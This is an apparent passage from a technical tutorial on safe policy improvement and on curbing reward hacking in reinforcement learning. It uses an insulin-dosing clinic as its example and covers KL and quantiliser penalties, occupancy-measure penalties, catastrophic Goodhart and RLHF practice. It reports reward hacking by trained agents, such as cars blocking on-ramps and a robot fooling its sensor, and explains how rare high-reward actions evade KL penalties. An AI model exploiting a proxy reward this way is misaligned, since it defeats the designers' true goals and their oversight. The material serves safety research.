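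Delgrange and colleagues require the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to stay between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, a dose that the clinic gives 1% of the time must stay between 0.9% and 1.1%. Unlike an average KL limit, this limit applies in every state. They prove that if there are finitely many states and actions and the first policy gives every action some probability, repeatedly choosing the best policy within these limits steadily improves the policy until it is optimal.

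When the policy learns inside the model, its true gain is at least its gain in the model minus an error

ζ = L × (e_R/γ + K e_P) × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

Here L is the average episode length, e_R and e_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states on the current policy's data, K measures how sharply values can change between similar states, and D is the largest ratio between new and old action probabilities. D must be less than 1/γ.

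Unlike SPIBB's theorem, this formula doesn't require counting visits to every state, but it is still demanding. Suppose γ = 0.9, episodes last 100 meals, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward error is only 0.001, and predictions of the next state are perfect. Returns then can't exceed 10. ζ is about 3.2 at D = 1.05 and about 13 at D = 1.1, so at D = 1.1 the guarantee is empty because ζ exceeds the largest possible return.

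The algorithm, also called DeepSPI, subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage inside PPO's objective, so that PPO's limit on policy changes also covers changes in how the network represents states. In a small maze built to make a network merge two states it should separate, PPO merged them and earned about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and earned about 8. DeepSPI also improved on PPO across 57 Atari games, with the previous action repeated at random 30% of the time.

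These results mostly show that the extra terms help the network learn. The policies in the main experiment were trained on real game play, not on games simulated by the model. A variant trained on simulated games made progress in several games, but its median score was below the other methods'. PPO's objective only discourages large policy changes, while the theorems assume a strict limit on them.

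### Planning against a set of possible dynamics

All these guarantees compare two policies in one environment. Suppose the clinic expects some of next year's patients to respond differently but doesn't know how.

A *Markov decision process* is the formal name for the combination of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single dynamics T with an *uncertainty set* 𝒰, a collection of dynamics that the planner considers possible. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the main theory in 2005. The planner looks for the policy with the best return under the worst dynamics in the set, by repeating the update

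V(s) ← max over a of [ min over T in 𝒰(s, a) of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′)) ]

For each action, the update finds the member of the set that gives it the lowest value, and then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose that a new dose is worth +10 points with probability p and −20 otherwise, while the trusted dose is always worth 5. The new dose's expected value is 30p − 20. If the clinic estimates p at 0.9, the new dose is worth 7 and an ordinary planner adopts it. A robust planner that allows p to be as low as 0.8 keeps the trusted dose, because the new dose's worst-case value is 4. If p can't be below 0.85, the worst case is 5.5 and the robust planner adopts the new dose. It switches when its lower bound on p is about 0.833.

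If the patient's true p is 0.6, which is outside both sets, the new dose is worth −2. The planner with the narrower set chose the new dose and loses 7 points compared with the trusted dose, because its calculation covered only values of p from 0.85 upwards. The planner with the wider set avoids this loss because it had rejected the new dose.

The formula has a separate set 𝒰(s, a) for each state and action. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, means that the worst case for one dose in one state doesn't restrict the worst case for any other combination of state and dose. It lets the planner solve the problem one state at a time. Without it, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

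Rectangularity can also make the planner too cautious. Suppose a policy gives a large dose at breakfast and a small one at dinner, and every bad reading carries a penalty of 10 points. For an insulin-sensitive patient, the large breakfast dose causes a low 20% of the time and dinner is fine, so the expected penalty is 2. For an insulin-resistant patient, breakfast is fine but the small dinner dose causes a high 30% of the time, so the expected penalty is 3. A rectangular planner combines the worst breakfast with the worst dinner and computes an expected penalty of 5, which is correct only for a patient who is sensitive in the morning and resistant in the evening. No such patient exists if each patient's sensitivity is fixed.

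### Where the uncertainty set comes from

The clinic could derive the set from its records. If a dose went well for 90% of N independent patients, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives a lower limit for the true rate of

0.9 − √( ln(1/0.05) / 2N )

at 95% confidence. With 150 patients the limit is 0.8, and with 600 it is 0.85. So with 150 records the clinic keeps the trusted dose, and with 600 it switches.

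These sets account for sampling error but not for a different population. To cover a patient with p = 0.6, someone has to widen the set using other information, such as studies of patients the clinic doesn't treat or a doctor's judgement.

A margin measured under one policy can also fail under the next. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian whose path it can predict only roughly. Engineers could record how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path and use a high percentile as a safety margin. With 99 recorded runs and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the margin would be the 90th smallest error. This technique, *conformal prediction*, assumes that the next run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. But a smaller margin lets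 the car drive faster, and pedestrians react differently to a fast car, so the distribution can change.

Their method adds an allowance to the safety margin for the effect of the next policy change. For example, if pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted paths under the current plan, and the new plan can shift those paths by at most another 0.3 metres, the car needs a margin of 1.5 metres for its next set of runs. The engineers then measure the errors again. The guarantee requires a first plan that is already safe and a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, and it no longer holds if that limit is set too low.

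The same problem arises without pedestrians. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy that collects the data always stays safe, but a controller designed with the margin from those data can leave the safe region. The new controller takes different actions, for which the model's error is larger.

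### Comparing both doses in the same world

The certain 5 points made the comparison simple, because the trusted dose didn't depend on p. In practice, a patient who reacts badly to a new dose will often react badly to the usual one as well. Suppose the trusted dose is worth +8 with probability p and −20 otherwise, with the same p as the new dose:

| p | New dose | Trusted dose | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
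| 0.9 | 7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.85 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −3.2 | 1.2 |

The new dose is better for every p above zero. But a cautious clinic will reject it if it compares the new dose's worst-case value, 4, with the trusted dose's estimated value, 5.2. That comparison assumes the worst case only for the new dose.

Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow proposed a better comparison in 2016, which they called *robust baseline regret*. The planner looks for the policy π that maximises

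min over M in 𝒰 of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

where π_b is the trusted policy and M is an environment in the set. Both policies face the same M, so errors that affect both cancel, much as they do when SPIBB copies a rare dose. With p between 0.8 and 1, the smallest difference is 1.6, and the clinic adopts the new dose.

Baseline regret also prevents some changes that an ordinary robust planner would make. Suppose the only alternative to this risky trusted dose is a mild dose with a guaranteed value of 3. The robust planner switches to the mild dose because the trusted dose has a value of only 2.4 in its worst case. If p turns out to be 1, each patient is then 5 points worse off than before. A planner that uses baseline regret keeps the trusted dose, because the trusted policy always scores zero and the mild dose scores −5 when p is 1. The policy it chooses is therefore at least as good as the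 trusted one in every environment in the set.

Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier. The minimum has to use the same environment for both policies in every state, so the planner can't solve the problem one state at a time.

Although p = 0.6 is outside the set, the new dose is still better than the risky trusted dose in this example because the shift hurts both doses in the same way. When the trusted dose had a guaranteed value of 5, the same shift turned the new dose from an improvement into a loss.

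### Adapting to a new task without forgetting the old one

A planner with an uncertainty set chooses one policy for all the dynamics in that set. A clinic that starts treating children may instead prefer to retrain its adult policy on the new patients, but the policy can then lose behaviour that kept adults safe. *SafeAdapt*, by Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), locks part of the policy's behaviour before retraining starts.

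The engineers need a rule that labels each action in each state of the old task as safe or unsafe, such as "never give a large dose below 110 mg/dL". They don't need a model of the dynamics. The method then has three stages:

1. List every state in the old task that has at least one unsafe action, with its safe actions.
2. Find a box around the trained network's parameters, as large as possible, within which every network is provably safe in all the listed states. Each parameter has its own range.
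3. Train on the new task with any gradient-based method. After each step, move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

To check a whole box, the method calculates the range of outputs that the parameters in the box can produce. It then requires the total probability of the safe actions to stay above a threshold in every listed state. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability of more than 1/3 and every unsafe action has less than 1/3, so a policy that takes the most probable action always takes a safe one. A threshold of 1/2 would be too low. If two safe doses have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the safe doses total 0.61 but the policy gives the unsafe dose.

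Anisimov and colleagues tested this on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the new task moves the holes. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The results for the 4×4 lake are averages over ten runs:

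| Retraining method | Old task: risky states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | New task: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Errors in a few states were enough to make nearly every episode of the old task unsafe. The penalty helped but did not prevent this, because a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

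In the other world, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones without being told which task it is in. SafeAdapt again handled every risky state in the old task safely, compared with 93% for the other two methods, but its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted retraining. Its performance on the new task dropped slightly on the largest lake tested, 8×8.

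The certificate covers only the old task. In tests, the agents also avoided the holes in the new lake, but the method didn't guarantee this. A clinic that retrains its adult policy for children could prove that the new policy still obeys the adult rules, but that wouldn't show it is safe for children. The method also needs a finite list of states, so with the detailed dosing records, the clinic would have to check every risky state among 132 million. The range calculation becomes less precise as networks grow, and the method can return a box too small to contain any policy that does well on the new task.

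### Blending a safe controller with a learner

RL-AR, short for reinforcement learning with adaptive regularisation, is meant for a single patient whose physiology differs from the model the clinic has. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) combine two controllers. One plans several steps ahead with the estimated model and rejects any plan that would cross a safety limit. It plans again at every step, so it only ever carries out the first action of each plan. The other is a reinforcement learner that starts without a model and learns from the real patient. The patient receives

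a = β(s) × a_safe + (1 − β(s)) × a_learner

The weight β(s) on the safe controller's dose depends on the state. It starts close to 1 in every state and falls where the learner's value estimates are higher for its own doses than for the safe ones. If the safe controller recommends 4 units and the learner recommends 8, the patient gets 4.2 units at β = 0.95 and 7 at β = 0.25. Mixing the doses this way is equivalent to penalising the learner for leaving the safe dose, with a penalty weight of β/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.95 and 1/3 at β = 0.25.

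The learner gets few updates from states the patient rarely enters, so β tends to stay high there and the safe controller dominates the blend. Tian and colleagues prove that the difference in return between the blended policy and the safe controller shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, and that the blend can still reach the best possible policy if the learner does.

They tested it in four simulations and counted how many of the first 100 training episodes ended in failure, averaged over five runs. The glucose tasks use either insulin alone or insulin with glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose.

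| Method | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic (the learner alone) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

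Residual policy learning also starts from a safe controller, but it adds the learner's correction without regularising it. Constrained policy optimisation is the trust-region method with safety limits described above, and SEditor learns to alter actions that might be unsafe. Both had to encounter failures before learning to avoid them, so small steps didn't prevent failures. Training on the estimated model beforehand reduced failures for all three methods that had no safe controller, but nearly always left some.

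After training, RL-AR performed far better than the safe controller alone in all four tasks. In the insulin-only task, for instance, RL-AR scored −1.37 and the safe controller −4.55, where higher is better. RL-AR also matched or beat the unrestricted learner, so its early caution did little to reduce its final performance.

Blending works for insulin because any dose between two safe doses is usually safe too. It wouldn't work for a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right, since the average of the two routes hits the obstacle.

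RL-AR's safety also depends on how accurate the estimated model is. Tian and colleagues changed two parameters of the simulated patient and counted failures again. RL-AR tolerated large errors, failing only when one parameter was at most 3/8 of the model's value and the other at most 6/16. In the worst combinations, all of the first 100 episodes failed. The safe controller caused all of these failures. Its forecasts were wrong for that patient, and because its starting weight was high, the patient received almost exactly the doses it recommended. The learner could correct the controller only after observing the harm. Before using such a system, a clinic could run the same test on its own simulator to find out how unusual a patient must be for the safe controller to fail.

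## Penalising distance from the imitated policy

SPIBB, CQL and RL-AR all assume the reward measures what the clinic wants. Suppose the clinic instead trains its controller on the proxy reward from the first section, which counts only readings above 180 and so favours overdosing. The remaining safeguard is to penalise the controller for departing from an *imitation prior*, a behavioural clone of the clinician.

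### What the penalty does to the best policy

Write π₀(a) for the prior's probability of a dose in some state, and r(a) for the proxy reward that the dose leads to, including later rewards. Training maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Writing out the KL divergence and merging the two sums gives

−β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / (π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)) )

The quantities π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) don't add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

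π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The objective is now β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Lambert calls π\* the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. It is the prior with each action's probability multiplied by an exponential in its reward.

Suppose that at 210 mg/dL the clone gives an overdose one time in a thousand, and that an overdose earns 10 more points than any other dose because it prevents ten later highs. With β = 1, the overdose has a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22.0, against 0.999 for everything else. Its probability under π\* is 22.0/23.0, or about 0.96. The divergence is

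0.957 ln(0.957/0.001) + 0.043 ln(0.043/0.999) ≈ 6.4 nats

The controller gains about 9.6 points and loses 6.4 to the penalty, for a net score of 3.1. Copying the clinician would score 0.01. The divergences at each step add up over an episode, and a designer can limit their total, called the *KL budget*, instead of fixing β.

An action with prior probability 0.001 becomes more likely than not once its advantage exceeds β ln 999, or 6.9β. Making it ten times rarer raises that threshold by only 2.3β. The clinic could increase β, but that also suppresses good changes. The last column below covers a different state, where a better dose has a prior probability of 0.2 and a real advantage of 1 point:

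| β | Probability of the overdose | Probability of the better dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.23 |

At β = 5 the overdose is rare, but the controller is hardly better than the clone.

### Choosing the distance

Other measures of distance lead to very different policies. Suppose the proxy values of a small, medium, large and excessive dose are 0, 6, 9.5 and 10. The table gives the best policy under each measure, with a penalty weight of 1 for the penalties:

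| Distance | Small | Medium | Large | Overdose | Overdose, if the prior never gives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Prior) | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 |
| KL(policy ‖ prior) | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.833 | 0.014 | 0 |
| KL(prior ‖ policy) | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.197 | 0.623 | 0.62 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.901 | 0.90 |
| χ² divergence | 0 | 0.707 | 0.290 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 |

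Penalising KL(policy ‖ prior) protects the patient here by favouring the large dose, which scores almost as well as the overdose on the proxy and is 99 times as common in the prior. In the earlier example, no familiar dose scored close to the overdose, so the policy shifted to the overdose.

KL(prior ‖ policy) only requires the controller to keep some probability on everything the clinician does. The controller can do this with a small penalty and put the remaining probability on an action she has never taken.

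Under total variation, moving 1% of probability from one dose to another incurs the same penalty whichever doses are involved. Any probability that moves therefore goes to the dose with the highest proxy score, however rare it is, and a mistake in the proxy does the most damage there. A dose loses all its probability if it scores more than β below the top, and keeps its prior probability if it scores closer than that. The large dose gains nothing, although it scores only half a point less than the top dose.

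The *χ² divergence* is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 over the new policy's actions. CQL's penalty has the same form, and both discourage actions that are rare under π₀ much more strongly than KL does.

### Capping the probability ratio

The last row of the table is a *quantiliser*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem she was addressing with an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks actions by proxy score, keeps the top-scoring fraction q of the prior's probability, and samples from that part in proportion to the prior. With q = 0.1, the top tenth here consists of the overdose (0.001) and the large dose (0.099), which the quantiliser chooses 1% and 99% of the time.

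No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, a limit that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes in closed form, including for tied scores. Adding up over any set of bad outcomes gives

P(bad outcome under the quantiliser) ≤ P(bad outcome under the prior) / q

This holds even if nobody lists the bad outcomes. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that not needing a list is useful because a teacher writing a reward may forget some failures, but shouldn't omit mistakes that they often make themselves.

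A KL limit gives no comparable protection. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the prior. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of an event from 0.001 to about 0.43, while the quantiliser can't raise it above 0.01.

The cap must be loose enough to allow improvement but tight enough to limit harm. If the prior causes harm one time in a thousand, q = 0.01 allows harm up to 10% of the time, and q = 0.001 allows it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is safe as long as the heap stays large.

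Repeated choices weaken the cap. If the controller quantilises the dose at each of three daily meals at q = 0.1, a day with three overdoses can become 1,000 times as likely as under the imitated policy. The clinic could quantilise over whole days instead. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of quantilisation that covers sequences of decisions.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted distribution comes from. In the clinic it comes from a clone of the clinician. If the clone prescribes an overdose 1% of the time in a state where the clinician never would, a policy capped at ten times the clone's probabilities can do so up to 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty against an imitation has a related weakness after unprecedented events.

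### Penalising where the policy ends up

All the distances so far compare actions in a given state, so policies that are close by these measures can still reach very different states. Suppose a clinician permanently stops a patient's insulin treatment at one meal in 10,000, and a controller rewarded for saving money does so at one in 100. The divergence is only 0.036 nats per meal until treatment stops. But over 100 meals, the controller's patients go untreated at 37% of meals, compared with 0.5% for the clinician's. After treatment stops, the controller keeps saving money at every later meal and receives no further penalty.

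A policy's *occupancy measure*, μ_π(s, a), is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and a trusted base policy. They call a proxy reward reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

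Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. At χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25, so it does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also suggests a penalty weight, which falls as the correlation rises. Setting this weight requires knowing r, so someone has to score a sample of the clinician's recorded meals by the standard the clinic really cares about.

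Like SPIBB's theorem, this one covers a single environment. r may differ for a new kind of patient, for instance because doses that used to prevent highs now cause lows.

Occupancy measures can't be calculated directly for large problems, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, and a penalty based on this estimate is subtracted from the reward.

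They tested this on five tasks:

- In traffic control, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is minus the total commute time. The base policy follows a common model of human driving.
- In pandemic control, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In glucose control, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
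- In a language-model task, a small learned reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The base policy is the model after supervised training on example responses.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

Training on the proxy alone produced reward hacking every time. In the traffic task, for example, autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

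| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
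| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The difference between penalising distance in actions and in states is clearest in glucose control. Policies whose actions stayed close to the base policy's gave slightly less insulin at each step, and patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising distance in states recovered most of the possible improvement in this task, but very little in the pandemic task.

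A chatbot that writes a single response makes only one decision, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once language models train on long conversations and tool use.

These results use the best penalty weight for each method, as judged by the true reward, which a clinic training on a proxy couldn't measure in the same way. However, the occupancy penalties performed well over a wider range of weights, so a poorly chosen weight does less harm.

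### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any weight could have worked. They trained three policies in each of four grid worlds. The *frozen* policy learned in a safe version of the world, where hacking was impossible, and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy trained on the proxy in the full world, and the *oracle* trained there on the true reward. With the frozen policy as the reference, they looked for a weight λ at which the oracle had the highest value of

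proxy return − λ × (distance between occupancy measures)

Suppose the frozen, oracle and hacking policies earn proxy returns of 10, 14 and 40, the last two are at distances of 1 and 3 from the frozen one, and the penalty is λ times the distance. The oracle's penalised return is higher than the frozen policy's only if λ is below 4, and higher than the hacking policy's only if λ is above 13, so no λ ranks the oracle first. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 10, any λ between 2.9 and 4 would rank the oracle first.

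The researchers repeated the test over ten training runs, with two ways of adding randomness to the policies. The table gives the share of runs in which a suitable weight existed:

| Randomness | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to exp(value) | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to exp(value) | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
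| Random 5% of the time | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Random 5% of the time | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds earn points and rocks lose them, but a switch makes each rock earn 10 points under the proxy reward. This hack earns so much proxy reward that any penalty large enough to stop it also rules out the oracle.

A suitable weight can also differ from run to run, so even the non-zero figures make the penalty look better than it is. But this test compares three finished policies and doesn't train any policy with the penalty, so a fourth policy, better than the frozen one but worse than the oracle, might still have ranked first. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that their method can improve on the base policy, not that it finds the best one. For the clinic, the test means that a penalty works badly when the best treatment is very different from what the clinician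 does and a hack is only slightly different.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. It checks each new experience before the agent learns from it:

1. The agent first trains on *seed data* that contain no hacking, and learns a reward model and a value network from them.
2. It then acts in the full environment. If the reward it receives is close to the reward model's prediction, it learns from the experience as usual.
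3. Otherwise, it makes two temporary copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
4. It estimates the return of both copies using its current reward model and value network. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In Rocks and Diamonds, a copy that has learned to press the switch spends its time on rocks. The current reward model gives this a low score, so the agent rejects the experience. The method performed about as well as the oracle in the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

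The method needs seed data, which came from a safe version of each grid world or from random actions in the robot tasks. Without training on this data, it did no better than ordinary learning. It also needs a model of the environment to score the copies, and nearly all the experiments used the true dynamics for this. In Tomato Watering, it worked only with a model that tracked the real tomatoes rather than what the robot saw. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. If the reward model already assigns high value to the hack, the check does not block it.

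Much of the protection may come from the seed data alone. A simpler agent that never updated its first reward model and ran no checks matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, though it failed badly where that model was wrong. In a clinic, the method would reject a reward hack only after a patient had experienced it, so it should be used in a simulator.

### Why rare, enormous errors defeat a KL penalty

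Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as the true value plus an error, and find that the penalty's effect depends on how often the prior's own behaviour leads to very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose a policy copies the prior except for a probability of 10/x, with which it produces an outcome whose proxy reward is at least x. This adds at least about 10 to the average, however large x is. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the prior exceeds x with probability 1/x², and for a light tail, where the probability is e⁻ˣ:

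| x | How often the policy does it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the proxy gain stays the same. Replacing the 10 with a larger number increases the gain, and the divergence still shrinks towards zero. So for any gain and any KL budget, some policy achieves that gain within the budget. The formula for π\* also fails, because Z is infinite for every β.

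If the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy can earn a very high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the prior stays near zero, yet have a true value no better than the prior's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The training run looks ideal, but a designer could catch the problem by checking the median reward, which hardly changes, and by reading the few episodes that earn most of the total.

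Switching to occupancy measures doesn't help if the penalty is still a KL divergence. The χ² divergence works better because it stays at about 100 in every row of the heavy-tailed example. Capping the probability ratio at 1/q also helps, because the average size of the error can't exceed 1/q times its average under the prior. Kwa and colleagues show that this protection disappears if the designer keeps raising the proxy score an outcome needs to be accepted. When errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted outcomes then returns to the prior's average.

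They prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit if the errors and the true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and the true value is unbounded above. They also say that independence seems not to hold in practice. The overdose example shows why this matters. Its proxy scores all lie between 0 and 10, so they have no heavy tail, but the proxy's error is largest for the harmful dose.

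To see which case applies to language models, they tested two reward models. The scores of 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Later reward models could behave differently, though training might not find the low-divergence policies, since other policies also score well. Keeping the reward within fixed limits rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The clinic's reward is already limited to between −5 and +1 per reading, as long as a faulty sensor can't record a score outside that range.

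### What language-model training does now

The KL penalty is used mainly to train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a model is first trained to imitate good responses, and this model becomes the reference. People then compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference.

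Lambert reports that the first such system for language models adjusted β automatically to keep the model near a target divergence from the reference. β rose by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and fell when it was below. Later recipes returned to a small fixed β. When the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics, many recipes dropped the penalty. Lambert argues that such rewards are much harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. They can still be exploited, however, and Opryshko and colleagues cite several reports of reward hacking in language models.

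By 2026, developers were also dropping the penalty when training models that use tools over many steps. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When developing TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

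The replacements solve a different problem, which is that the copy of the model that generates the text can differ from the copy being updated because it is slightly older or runs on different software. In TMax, this difference caused instability in conversations of more than ten model turns but not in those of fewer than five. One method, DPPO, estimates the total variation between the two copies at each token (a word or part of a word) and leaves out tokens where it is too large. GLM and Kimi use similar filters. Like the trust regions in the previous section, these filters don't limit long-run drift from the original model.

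Lambert cites work finding that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on solutions near the starting model, measured by KL divergence. In a study of visual navigation, the test replaced directions such as "north" with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training on examples cut it to 1.3%. This is good evidence that the method preserves existing skills under a modest environment shift. But nothing enforces this closeness, so it offers no assurance against a high-reward hack that the model discovers for itself.

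Another approach is to apply the penalty selectively. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for image generators, starts from the formula for π\*, under which the relative probability of two images depends on the difference in their proxy rewards. The penalty is needed only where the proxy gets that difference wrong. GARDO therefore compares each image's rank under the proxy with its rank under two other reward models, and penalises only the roughly 10% of images that the proxy overrates most. He, Ye and colleagues report that this is enough to prevent reward hacking, though it depends on the other models not sharing the proxy's mistakes. GARDO also replaces the reference with a recent version of the policy from time to time. This makes learning faster, but the penalty then no longer measures distance from the original model.

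*Pessimistic reward models* apply caution to the reward instead of the policy, much as CQL applies it to the value estimates. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first fit a reward model to people's choices as usual. They then sample several responses to each prompt, pick the one with the highest score, and train the reward model to lower that score relative to those of a reference policy's responses. A second term keeps the model accurate on the original choices, which prevents it from simply lowering every score. They then train the language model on the corrected reward without any KL penalty.

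On a task of summarising posts, the best of several responses, chosen using the corrected reward, beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. Full reinforcement learning on the corrected reward produced a policy that performed well despite a large KL divergence from the data. A large divergence is therefore not proof of reward hacking, and a KL penalty would have excluded this policy.

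The method still depends on what the data cover. Xu and colleagues prove that choosing the response with the highest corrected reward does about as well as choosing by any other reward, provided the comparison data cover the responses the other reward would pick. A clinic using the same approach would need its clinicians' comparisons to include overdoses. If the clinicians had compared only small and medium doses, whether an overdose got a low score would depend on whether the correction step had sampled it.

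## Why the penalty weakens in situations nobody demonstrated

The penalties in the previous section measure the controller's distance from a clone of the clinician, but the clinic cares about the controller's distance from the clinician herself. In a July 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues argue that these distances differ most in situations the records don't cover, and that a capable agent can exploit the difference.

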